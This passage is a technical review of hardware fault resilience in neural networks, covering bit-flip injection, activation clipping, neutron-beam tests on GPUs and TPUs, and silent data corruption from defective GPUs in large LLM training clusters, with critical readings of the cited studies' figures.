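FT2 assumes that ECC protects the weights. For hardware without ECC, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs*, propose FlipGuard, which protects the exponent bits and fine-tunes the model to correct errors by itself. On the film-review test SST-2, it reduced BERT's accuracy loss by 9.27 (probably percentage points) at a bit-flip rate that is probably 1%; the abstract gives no units. It also lowered GPT-2's perplexity on Wikipedia text by 36.35 points, which is hard to judge without the starting value, since a fall from 70 to 34 would matter far more than one from 5,000 to 4,964.

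FlipGuard protects selected bits rather than neurons, so its results, like those for hardened latches, are evidence about bit position. The protected part isn't always small, since half the bits in BF16 are exponent bits. FlipGuard also combines two protective measures, so its improvement over an unprotected model doesn't show how much comes from protecting the exponent bits alone.

### What clipping misses

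Clipping doesn't correct a harmful error that stays within the normal range. In the toy network, raising neuron B from 0 to 2 changes the answer from truck to bird, but if B's normal values go up to 3, clipping leaves the 2 unchanged. Clipping also can't restore a large value that a fault has made small, because the small value is also within the normal range.

Steering networks have no margin to absorb the error that remains after clipping. Tighter limits reduce this error but make the network less accurate when there is no fault. For the retrained Dave, Chen and colleagues lowered the limits from the largest activations in the training sample to the 99.9th percentile. The share of faults that moved the steering angle by more than 120° fell from 2.23% to 0.27%, but the average error without a fault rose from 2.65° to 2.88°.

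Clipping can also distort correct values when the inputs are unfamiliar. In VGG16, normal values exceeded Ranger's limits in only 5 of 50,000 cases, but those pictures came from the same collection as the training data. Pictures taken at night or in fog might produce activations above the limits more often. Wider limits would prevent this distortion but let larger errors through. In the worked example, the answer stays the same when the limit rises from 20 to 40, because the shift of 1.185 is smaller than the margin of 1.5. At a limit of 60, the shift is 1.785, and the fault changes the answer again.

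## Particle beams and low-level injection as checks on the fault model

Most of the experiments so far flip one bit of one value. When a real particle strikes a transistor, the surrounding circuit determines how many values go wrong and by how much. Researchers can check the single-bit fault model by exposing a working chip to a particle beam or by simulating faults closer to the hardware.

### How a beam experiment works

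In a beam test, a chip runs the same network repeatedly while neutrons pass through it. A computer outside the beam compares each output with that of a fault-free run and restarts the program if it stops responding. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues, 2022) reports tests at two facilities, ChipIR in Britain and LANSCE in the United States, whose neutrons have energies similar to those in the atmosphere. The beam delivered about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second, compared with a natural rate of 13 per square centimetre per hour at sea level. By these figures, an hour in the beam equals about 110,000 years of normal operation.

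The researchers scale the error count to natural conditions:

FIT = errors ÷ (neutrons per cm²) × 13 × 10^9

If a chip has 100 errors in 24 hours, during which it receives 3 × 10^11 neutrons per square centimetre, its natural error rate is about 4.3 FIT. This scaling assumes that two neutrons almost never cause errors in the same run, so the researchers kept the rate below one error per 1,000 runs.

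The beam reaches the whole chip, including schedulers and control circuits that software can't corrupt directly. But the researchers see only the output, so they can't tell where a neutron struck, and a masked fault leaves no record. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues also published only relative rates, to protect business-sensitive information, so their results can't be compared with the 10 FIT limit for cars.

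### Results from two GPUs

The tests used an older GPU, the Tesla K40, and a newer one, the V100. The networks were three object detectors (YOLOv1, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN) and the classifier ResNet. An error was critical if it changed the detected objects or the class, and tolerable if it changed only the numbers in the last layer. The table gives the share of the detectors' silent errors that were critical.

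| Network and GPU | ECC off | ECC on |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv1, K40 | 8% | 61% |
| Faster R-CNN, K40 | 5% | 25% |
| YOLOv3 in FP16, V100 | – | 21% |
| YOLOv3 in FP32, V100 | – | 27% |

Crashes were more common than silent errors in every configuration. Turning ECC on raised the crash rate by up to 30%, because ECC stops the program when it finds two flipped bits.

The researchers conclude that ECC removes many tolerable errors but doesn't reduce critical ones. It doesn't cover the arithmetic or scheduling circuits, where faults tend to corrupt several values at once.

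They report that ECC made silent errors 21% less frequent in YOLOv1 and 13.6% less frequent in Faster R-CNN, but more likely the error rates fell to 21% and 13.6% of their earlier values. Of every 100 errors in YOLOv1 without ECC, 8 were critical. If ECC had removed only 21% of the errors, 79 would remain and 48 of them would be critical, six times as many as before. If the rates instead fell to 21% and 13.6%, critical errors would go from 8 to about 13 in YOLOv1 and from 5 to about 3 in Faster R-CNN, which fits the conclusion much better.

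### Why 61% and 1% can describe the same network

The 61% is a share of the errors that reached the output. The SDC probabilities of around 1% from neuron-level injection are shares of all injected faults. An invented example with 10,000 faults shows how both can be true of one network:

| | ECC off | ECC on |
|---|---|---|
| Faults | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Output changed in any way | 1,225 | 161 |
| Detected objects changed | 98 | 98 |
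| Critical share of changed outputs | 8% | 61% |
| Critical share of all faults | 0.98% | 0.98% |

A beam experiment can't supply the first row because masked faults aren't counted. In this example, the critical share rises from 8% to 61% only because ECC has removed harmless errors, so the 61% doesn't contradict the claim that networks mask most faults. Failures per hour of operation avoid the problem because they don't depend on how many faults were masked.

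### One particle, many wrong values

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues also irradiated GPUs that were multiplying matrices, the operation that makes up 70% to 86% of the work in their networks. A single particle usually corrupted more than one number in the result. Some errors filled part of a row or column, and others a rectangular block. The researchers attribute the blocks to faults in scheduling or synchronisation. A GPU runs its threads in groups of 32, called warps, and a fault in the circuits that manage a warp can affect all 32 results.

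When the researchers flipped one bit in an instruction's result instead, only one number in the matrix was ever wrong. They therefore added three fault models based on circuit-level simulations of a GPU: a random value in one thread, a random value in every thread of a warp, and a zero in every thread of a warp. They injected each kind of fault 2,000 times into YOLOv3 at each precision.

| Injected fault | Outcome counted | FP16 | FP32 |
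|---|---|---|---|
| One flipped bit | any change in output | 9.3% | 2.9% |
| Zero in 32 threads | any change in output | 13.7% | 4.0% |
| Random value in one thread | critical error | 26.9% | 39.0% |
| Random value in 32 threads | critical error | 45.7% | 50.1% |

If these figures are all shares of injected faults, as the paper's totals suggest, the size of the error mattered more than the number of wrong values. In FP32, zeroing 32 values did little more harm than flipping one bit, while replacing a single value with a random one did far more. Using random values across the whole warp added only 11 percentage points. A random 32-bit pattern exceeds a million in magnitude about 42% of the time, whereas a random bit flip hits the highest exponent bit only 3% of the time.

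The four fault models together produced 3.53 times as many critical errors as single bit flips in FP16 and 8.66 times as many in FP32. The researchers report that the combined share of critical errors was close to the beam result, and conclude that single flips are unrealistic.

The beam and injection results agree less closely than they appear to, because here too the percentages seem to have different denominators, all injected faults for injection and changed outputs for the beam. In FP32, the two random-value models alone would make at least 22% of all injected faults critical, which is near the beam's 27%. But only 25.7% of injected faults changed the output, so at least 87% of the changed outputs were critical, about three times the beam's share.

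The choice of images may explain part of this gap, because the researchers injected faults only on video frames that had already produced critical errors in the beam. They also used the four fault models equally often, without measuring how often each kind of fault occurs. The experiment gives good evidence that real faults often corrupt several values, but it doesn't establish the right mix of faults to inject.

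### Injection at different levels

The closer an injection is to the hardware, the more kinds of fault it can represent and the longer it takes.

| Method | Faults covered | Speed | What researchers can trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron or weight injection | wrong data values | over 100 million injections in one study | the error's path through the network |
| Instruction injection | wrong results and memory addresses | thousands of runs per model | the instruction and often the layer |
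| Circuit simulation | faults in any modelled circuit | an estimated 480,000 hours for one matrix-multiplication test | every signal |
| Neutron beam | any neutron-induced fault in the exposed chip | 110,000 years of exposure per hour | only the output |

Circuit simulation is only as realistic as its model of the chip, and researchers often simulate older or reconstructed GPUs because manufacturers keep their current designs secret. Cross-layer tools reduce the running time by simulating the circuit only where the fault occurs and running the rest of the network as ordinary software. *ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) presents one such tool for systolic arrays, the grids of multipliers in many accelerators.

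In *Demystifying GPU Reliability* (2021), Fernandes dos Santos, Sastry Hari and colleagues made the most direct comparison of injection and beams. They ran 15 programs, including two YOLO detectors, in the beam for a total of 1,224 hours. They also predicted each program's failure rate by measuring the error rates of individual GPU components in the beam, then using single-bit injection to estimate how often an error in each component would reach the output.

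For most programs, the predicted rate of silent errors was within a factor of five of the measured rate. That is useful for finding the least reliable program, but a predicted rate of 3 FIT could be 15 FIT in practice, which is above the limit for cars. The method underestimated the crash rate by orders of magnitude, because most crashes came from parts of the chip that the injectors couldn't reach.

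This result is compatible with the later finding that single flips are too mild. The 2021 study counted any change in the output as an error, whereas the 2022 study measured how many errors changed the detected objects. Single flips may predict fairly well how often a GPU gives a wrong number but underestimate the damage that follows.

### Language models at the instruction level

Chai and colleagues used an extended version of the same instruction-level injector, NVBitFI, to inject faults into different sizes of GPT2, Llama3.2 and Qwen3, from 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters. They injected one fault per run, and in 78.3% of runs every token matched the fault-free text.

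Crashes probably made up most of the other 21.7%. In a separate test with 3,000 faults per model, the researchers counted 200 silent corruptions. Even if that count is for each model rather than all six together, the rate would be 6.7%, leaving about 15% for crashes.

Neuron-level injection misses most of these crashes. They came mainly from integer instructions, which calculate memory addresses. Floating-point instructions were less vulnerable but caused 59% of the silent corruptions. Of the 200 corruptions, 178 involved wrong numbers and 22 involved wrong addresses, such as a correct result being written to the wrong place. As in neuron-level experiments, very large errors were a major cause of the corruptions.

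The trends by model size and task are less certain. The larger model of each pair was less reliable in 11 of 18 comparisons, including all three on GSM8K. Performance on summarising and predicting Wikipedia text fell most as the number of faults rose. GSM8K was fairly robust, with some models still correct in about 60% of runs after eight faults, but Sun and colleagues found it the most vulnerable of their tasks.

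Chai and colleagues used only one question or passage per task because each run was slow, so the differences may be specific to those texts. GPT2 normally solves about 1% of GSM8K problems, and the researchers had to pick one that it reliably got right.

### Vision transformers in the beam

Newer experiments recover some of the information missing from beam tests. In *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU*, Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues (2025) tested six vision transformers on a small Google accelerator that uses 8-bit integers. They also ran parts of two of the models separately in the beam, recorded the wrong outputs, and later inserted them into the complete models to see whether the classification changed.

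The 266 hours of tests were equivalent to about 29 million years of natural exposure. (The paper gives 258 billion years, but that number matches the total in hours.) Few errors changed the classification of the complete models, and when one did, the expected class was among the top five. Unlike on the GPUs, crashes were rarer than silent errors, partly because the accelerator's control software ran on a separate computer outside the beam.

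The transformer layers produced the most errors, but these rarely changed the model's answer. The patch embedding is the first step, which turns pieces of the image into vectors. Errors there changed the answer 15% of the time in the smaller model and 20% in the larger one. Coelho and colleagues suggest that this happens because the patch embedding condenses the image, feeds every later layer and has no residual connection around it. The patch embedding takes so little computation that duplicating it would add almost nothing to the running time.

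Harmful and harmless errors had about the same average size when they left the irradiated part. With 8-bit integers, an error's location may therefore matter more than its size.

Other beam work supports correcting large values. *Cross-Layer Reliability Evaluation and Efficient Hardening of Large Vision Transformers Models* (2024) combines more than 70 hours of beam testing with software injection on 12 models. Its protection method, tuned with the experimental data, corrected 90.7% of critical failures and increased running time by as little as 5.61%.

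The choice of images can change all of these rates. In their review *Reliability Assessment of Deep Neural Networks and Accelerators Across Design Stages*, Ahmadilivani, Cherezova and colleagues (2026) report that choosing images by the model's confidence changed failure rates by up to a factor of ten, both in the beam and in software. Rahman and colleagues found that an image's difficulty hardly mattered, but they tested only single bit flips in 32-bit floating point.

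### Critical neurons when many values are wrong

None of these studies ranks individual neurons under faults that corrupt many values, so whether the same neurons stay critical is an open question. They may not, because errors that are harmless alone can change the answer together. Suppose "truck" leads "bird" by 1.5, and a fault corrupts 32 neurons at once, each raising "bird" by 0.1 relative to "truck". Together the errors shift the scores by 3.2, which is enough to change the answer. Testing one neuron at a time would classify all 32 as safe, because no single error exceeds the margin.

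A neuron's risk also depends on which other neurons the chip computes alongside it. That grouping can change with the GPU, number format and software library, even for the same network. Ahmadilivani and colleagues found a similar effect for whole layers. They simulated VGG-19 on systolic arrays of four sizes, and the array size that made a layer least vulnerable varied from layer to layer.

Results about larger parts of a network, such as the patch embedding, are more likely to hold, because a fault that corrupts 32 neighbouring values usually stays within one layer at first. Very large values should also remain dangerous, since the danger doesn't depend on which neuron is affected.

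Triplicating selected neurons protects them only if the copies fail independently. If a GPU computes all three copies in the same warp, a fault that sets the whole warp to zero produces three matching wrong values, and the vote does not detect the error.

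## Hardware faults observed in data centres

Meta, Google and Alibaba have reported that about one in a thousand CPUs in their data centres silently produces wrong results, according to Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues (2025), in *Veritas*. The defects come from flaws that factory tests missed, variation between chips, and wear. Particle strikes don't usually cause much silent corruption in large data centres.

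A particle strike can cause an error in any chip but leaves the chip undamaged, so the same calculation will probably be right next time. A defective chip produces errors again when its flawed circuit receives data that expose the flaw. Suppose 1,000 chips together produce one error an hour. If particle strikes cause the errors, each chip produces about one every 1,000 hours and replacing a chip changes almost nothing, whereas if a single defective chip produces them all, removing it stops them. Repeating a calculation on the same chip will usually reveal an error caused by a particle strike, but a defective chip may give the same wrong answer twice.

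Over six years, Meta tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of devices that corrupt data. One of its test programs takes each machine out of service for a few minutes about every 60 days. Another runs for milliseconds alongside normal work and covers the fleet about once a week. The first detected 93% of the known defects and the second detected 77%, so neither is enough alone.

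The share of defective chips doesn't measure how often programs give wrong results. Chatzopoulos and colleagues found no public data on that rate, so they simulated permanent faults in the arithmetic circuits of five CPU designs. Faults in the vector units, which process several numbers at once, caused far more silent corruption than faults in the ordinary integer adders, whose errors often crash the program instead.

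### Defective GPUs at ByteDance

Training a language model repeats one step many thousands of times. Each step begins with a forward pass, which predicts some text and calculates the loss. A backward pass then calculates the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each weight, and an optimiser updates the weights. Large jobs run copies of the model on different data and average their gradients, so an error on one GPU can spread to every copy.

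*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's training clusters. Thirteen had disrupted training jobs, and the other ten had failed tests that used real training workloads.

About 25% of the faults appeared in tests before the GPUs went into service, 25% in the first two months, 10% within six months and 40% after about a year. Once a GPU began producing errors, it usually got worse. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. Zheng and colleagues conclude that ageing causes the faults, not manufacturing defects. The worsening supports this, but the dates alone don't, because a manufacturing defect that only certain data expose could go unnoticed for months.

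The faults also depended on the circuit. The researchers ran matrix multiplications in several number formats on four of the GPUs, using both the general-purpose cores and the tensor cores:

| GPU | General cores, FP32 | General cores, FP64 | Tensor cores, BF16 and FP16 | Tensor cores, TF32 and INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | correct | correct | correct |
| 2 | wrong | wrong | correct | wrong |
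| 3 | correct | wrong | correct | correct |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | correct | wrong |

All four GPUs passed in BF16 and FP16, so testing only those formats would have missed the faults. The researchers suggest that high-precision circuits fail more often because they are larger. Four GPUs are too few to show that 16-bit arithmetic is safe, and the other ByteDance study found a GPU whose matrix unit failed in BF16.

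Some GPUs made arithmetic errors only when the inputs lay in a certain range. The errors varied from less than 0.001 on one GPU to the order of 10,000 on another. ECC counts, temperature and clock speed looked the same as on healthy GPUs, so they did not reveal the errors.

The symptoms of hardware faults often look like software bugs. In one case, a GPU miscounted how many tokens to send to each expert in a mixture-of-experts model, and the program crashed later, at a line of code that was correct. In another, engineers started ten runs from the same saved state. The loss jumped in at least six of them, at different steps, while other runs proceeded normally.

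### Why standard tests miss defective GPUs

Operators usually look for defective GPUs with stress tests that repeat artificial calculations. Zheng and colleagues report that standard hardware tools found 30% of their confirmed defective GPUs, a program called GPU-Burn found 20%, and a method that searches for inputs that reveal defects found 37.5%.

ByteDance's own system, SDCHunter, replays the training that went wrong. It divides the cluster into two halves, gives both the same data, and compares short fingerprints of the values that pass between groups of layers. Training software normally adds numbers in varying orders, which changes the rounding, so ByteDance keeps the order constant. Healthy GPUs then produce identical results, down to the last bit. A mismatch narrows the fault to a group of GPUs, and a layer-by-layer comparison finds the faulty one. Training can resume without that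 group in under an hour.

ByteDance has used SDCHunter to handle 40 incidents, and the paper also reports 40 defective GPUs. SDCHunter detected 100% of the confirmed defective GPUs, but this rate may be too high because a defective GPU that it missed might never have been confirmed. When the researchers injected faults, it detected 91% of them.

Replay works less well for rare errors. Some GPUs gave a wrong result in every replay, and others in as few as one replay in 100 million. A fixed-length stress test will probably miss a GPU that fails this rarely, even if the test uses the right data.

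### Corruption over 35 million GPU hours

SDCHunter starts only after something looks wrong. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Aegis, which ByteDance runs during normal training. Aegis makes quick checks as the model trains and investigates suspicious results when the GPU would otherwise be idle.

One check uses the fact that there are two ways to calculate the row sums of a matrix product. Take

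A = (1, 2; 3, 4) and B = (5, 6; 7, 8)

where a semicolon separates the rows. The product is (19, 22; 43, 50), and its rows add up to 41 and 93. Multiplying A by the row sums of B, which are 11 and 15, also gives 41 and 93. If a fault changes the 22 to 30, the first row of the product adds up to 49, and the mismatch reveals the error.

Rounding also causes small mismatches, which in BF16 can hide a real fault. Tensor cores add up BF16 products in 32-bit precision, so Aegis calculates its sums before the final rounding. When the sums were calculated after that rounding, an error had to be roughly 10,000 times larger to be detected as reliably. When a mismatch exceeds a threshold, Aegis repeats part of the calculation and compares the results bit by bit.

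The other check is simpler. To save memory, training software often discards activations after the forward pass and recomputes them for the backward pass. Aegis compares fingerprints of the two versions, which should be identical.

In 35 million GPU hours, Aegis detected 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs and slowed training by 0.86%. Only three of the incidents caused a visible failure, such as a loss of NaN (not a number). Other checks found one more faulty GPU, which had produced errors in a part of the model that Aegis doesn't cover.

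On a job with 10,000 GPUs, this rate would mean one incident about every eight days. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) quotes similar reports from other companies. Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini, and Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days to silent corruption while training Llama 3 on up to 16,000 GPUs. Meta's figure works out to one interruption per 3.5 million GPU hours, compared with one visible failure per 12 million at ByteDance. Aegis may have caught some faulty GPUs before they caused a visible failure.

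### Recurring faults, not particle strikes

Every incident that Aegis confirmed came from a GPU that produced another error seconds to days later. Thirteen of the 18 incidents occurred in the first half of the period and five in the second, after ByteDance had removed some of the faulty GPUs. We would expect this pattern if a few faulty GPUs caused the errors, although the numbers are small.

Observing no particle strikes in 35 million hours is compatible with a rate of up to about 86 FIT per GPU at 95% confidence, even if Aegis had checked every operation. That rate hardly matters for a training cluster, but it is well above the 10 FIT limit for a chip in a car.

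Lei and colleagues also found that the errors were irregular even for identical calculations. They repeated one faulty matrix multiplication 920,000 times. The correct result was −8.58 × 10^20, but the GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. They report an error rate of 2 in a billion, which can't be a rate per repetition, because even three errors in 920,000 repetitions would be about 3 in a million.

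The detector's design may partly explain why all the incidents were irregular. If a GPU produces the same error in the original calculation and the repeat, the fingerprints match and the detector misses the error. Zheng and colleagues, who compared GPUs with each other, did find devices that produced errors every time.

Eight of the faulty machines were available for closer study. The manufacturer's tests, which take hours, identified two, and Aegis identified all eight over ten training runs each. These machines had passed stress tests before entering service, so their faults were probably hard to detect. Most had faults in matrix multiplication or attention. One had a memory fault that flipped a single bit without triggering ECC, although Zheng and colleagues rule out memory as a source of their incidents because ECC protects it.

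### The same training on healthy and faulty machines

ByteDance restarts a job from an earlier saved state when it confirms a fault, so its data don't show how the silent errors would have affected the finished model. Ma and colleagues, from Harvard and Amazon Web Services, tested this by deliberately training on faulty machines. They paired each of 15 machines that had failed Amazon's tests with a healthy one and ran the same training on both. Healthy machines always gave identical results, so any difference came from a fault.

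To measure individual errors, the researchers compared the output of each attention and feed-forward part on the faulty machine with the correct output, then overwrote the faulty machine's results with the correct ones so that errors couldn't build up. Three machines had no errors in this test. On ten of the other twelve, fewer than 2 in 100,000 forward attention values were wrong on average. On the worst machine, Node 11, 2.9% were wrong.

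At one point on Node 9, the wrong values in the backward pass of a feed-forward part differed from the correct ones by, on average, nearly 10^13 times the correct value. This ratio can exaggerate the error when the correct value is close to zero.

The effect on a whole training step was much smaller. When the weights were reset to the correct values after every step, the error in the gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's size. If one of 1,000 copies of a model had an error of that size, averaging the gradients would reduce it to about 0.005%, though averaging wouldn't help against a value a trillion times too large.

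When Ma and colleagues let errors build up during pretraining, the loss on all 15 machines was almost identical to the loss on the healthy one, but the weights drifted steadily away from the healthy model's. Node 13 made no errors until step 450, and then its weights drifted quickly. The weights drifted at similar rates on most machines, even though some machines made errors far more often than others. The researchers infer that the first errors push training onto a different path, and that ordinary training then carries the weights further apart.

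Such drift isn't necessarily damage. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a language model, to answer multiple-choice questions, and repeated the fine-tuning on a healthy machine with the training examples in a different order. The table gives each model's accuracy and, in brackets, how often its answers differed from those of the original healthy run.

| Machine | CosmosQA (reading) | MathQA (maths) | OpenbookQA (science) |
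|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 90.8% | 37.2% | 83.8% |
| Healthy, different order | 89.5% (6.7%) | 38.8% (56.8%) | 86.3% (18.7%) |
| Node 11 | 90.6% (4.5%) | 36.8% (38.5%) | 87.1% (15.6%) |
| Node 6 | 0% (100%) | 36.9% (36.8%) | 84.7% (16.3%) |

No faulty machine changed more answers on these three tests than reordering the data did, except Node 6 on CosmosQA. Three machines had sudden jumps in the loss on CosmosQA. Two recovered, but Node 6's jump came near the end of training, and the finished model got every question wrong. Guessing would have got some questions right, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers.

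In this case, a machine's average error rate didn't predict the harm it caused. Node 6 had seemed safe in the earlier tests, where fewer than 2 in a billion of its attention values were wrong and its gradient error never exceeded 0.4%. Node 11 made errors millions of times as often but produced a normal model.

These experiments ran the whole model on one faulty machine, which should exaggerate the effect compared with a job where thousands of healthy machines contribute. But the runs were short compared with a full training run. The researchers saw no loss jumps in pretraining and say longer runs or larger models might produce them.

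### Bit position, backward errors and duration

Faulty machines differ in so many ways that comparing them doesn't show which property of an error matters. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) instead injected controlled errors. They flipped bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications while training small Llama-type models in BF16 on one GPU.

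Only flips in the upper exponent bits measurably affected the final loss. When faults occurred in one training step in ten, flips in the fourth- and fifth-highest exponent bits raised the loss, and flips in the top three produced NaN (not-a-number) values. Flips in the sign and mantissa bits made no noticeable difference. This matches the results for trained models and suggests that a GPU whose errors stay below 0.001 would do little harm to training.

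Errors in the forward pass of a training step rarely affected the final loss, but errors in the backward pass enter the gradient and, through it, the weights. These backward errors raised the size of the gradient from its normal value of about 2 to between 100 and 10^19, and sometimes to infinity.

Gradient clipping, a standard safeguard, limits the damage by shrinking the whole gradient when it is too large. The correct values shrink along with the wrong one, as they do when a normalisation layer receives a huge number, so the step loses most of its information. If the gradient is infinite, clipping reduces it to zero, and the optimiser continues in the direction of earlier steps. In a large job, a fault in one GPU could therefore waste a step's work on all the others. Without clipping, a single huge error completely stopped the smallest model from learning.

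Altenbernd and colleagues studied the effect of fault duration by flipping the second-highest exponent bit in the same type of multiplication for different lengths of time. They repeated each test with ten random starting points and measured the loss after 1,000 steps.

| Steps with a fault | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 4.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |
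| 1 step, at step 500 | 4.30 |
| 5 steps in a row | 4.32 |
| 9 steps in a row | 4.35 |

A loss of 4.30 corresponds to a perplexity of about 74, and a loss of 7.38 to about 1,600. Nine consecutive faulty steps did about as much harm as the ten or so faulty steps scattered through training at a rate of 1 in 100. In this range, the number of faulty steps may matter more than whether they are consecutive.

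### Whether training absorbs errors or accumulates them

An error that a trained model masks does not carry over to the next run unless it is in stored data. An error during training can stay in the weights, but later steps can compensate for it, because each step uses a gradient computed at the current weights to reduce the loss.

Suppose a weight should be 2, and each training step removes 10% of the remaining error. A fault that raises the weight to 3 leaves an error of 1, which shrinks to 0.12 after 20 steps. If the same fault strikes every 100 steps, the weight recovers before the next one. If it strikes every ten steps, the error builds up to about 1.5, and if it strikes every step, to 10. The loss in the injection experiment followed a similar pattern, hardly changing when faults were rare and rising steeply when they left no time to recover.

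Real networks don't return to their original weights, because many different sets of weights work about equally well. This would explain how the weights on Amazon's faulty machines could keep drifting while the loss stayed normal. Zheng and colleagues also found that errors could be hard to detect from the loss. When they changed 10% of the values in training by 1% or 10%, the loss at first differed by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training continued.

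Recovery takes time, however. In a longer test of 10,000 steps, Altenbernd and colleagues injected a fault about once every 100 steps, each lasting one to five steps, in the most sensitive multiplications. The final loss of the 1.3-billion-parameter model rose from 3.26 to 3.34, and that of the smaller models rose slightly more. Each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. Recomputing a step when its weight update looked abnormal removed almost all of the increase in loss and took about 1% more time.

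If an incident occurs every week or two and sets training back 40 steps, it would hardly matter in a long run. This estimate assumes that each fault ends after a few steps, but a defective GPU can keep producing errors until someone removes it. Training also can't recover from an error that occurs at the end of the run, as probably happened on Node 6, or from a NaN (not-a-number) value, because any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN.

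### Gaps in the fleet evidence

All these counts leave out faults that nobody detected. Lei and colleagues ran Aegis's matrix checks on only a sample of operations to save time, and acknowledge that they can't rule out missed errors. Measurement can also suppress a fault. Zheng and colleagues found that two GPUs erred less often when they recorded intermediate values. Amazon's Node 14 rarely erred when the researchers compared every part of the model, but it erred in every step when they compared only the gradients. They suspect that pausing for comparisons reduces the load on the chip.

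Operators also publish only some of their data. Meta keeps its absolute defect rates confidential, so Chatzopoulos and colleagues give only relative ones. Zheng and colleagues report 40 defective GPUs but not how many they monitored, so the defect rate is unknown. The two ByteDance studies share several researchers and may include some of the same devices, so adding their counts could count some GPUs twice.

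None of these studies identifies critical neurons. Meta's Parameter Vulnerability Factor compares individual parameters, but it uses injected faults. ByteDance traces errors to a GPU, an operation and sometimes a circuit. In one case, Lei and colleagues found that the wrong numbers in a 768 by 2,048 matrix appeared at regular intervals, mostly in groups of four, and all came from one matrix unit. A value's position in the matrix determined whether it was wrong, regardless of how much the model depended on it. To learn whether errors in critical neurons caused the harm, an operator would have to record which neurons the faulty unit computed and then corrupt them one at a time on a healthy machine.
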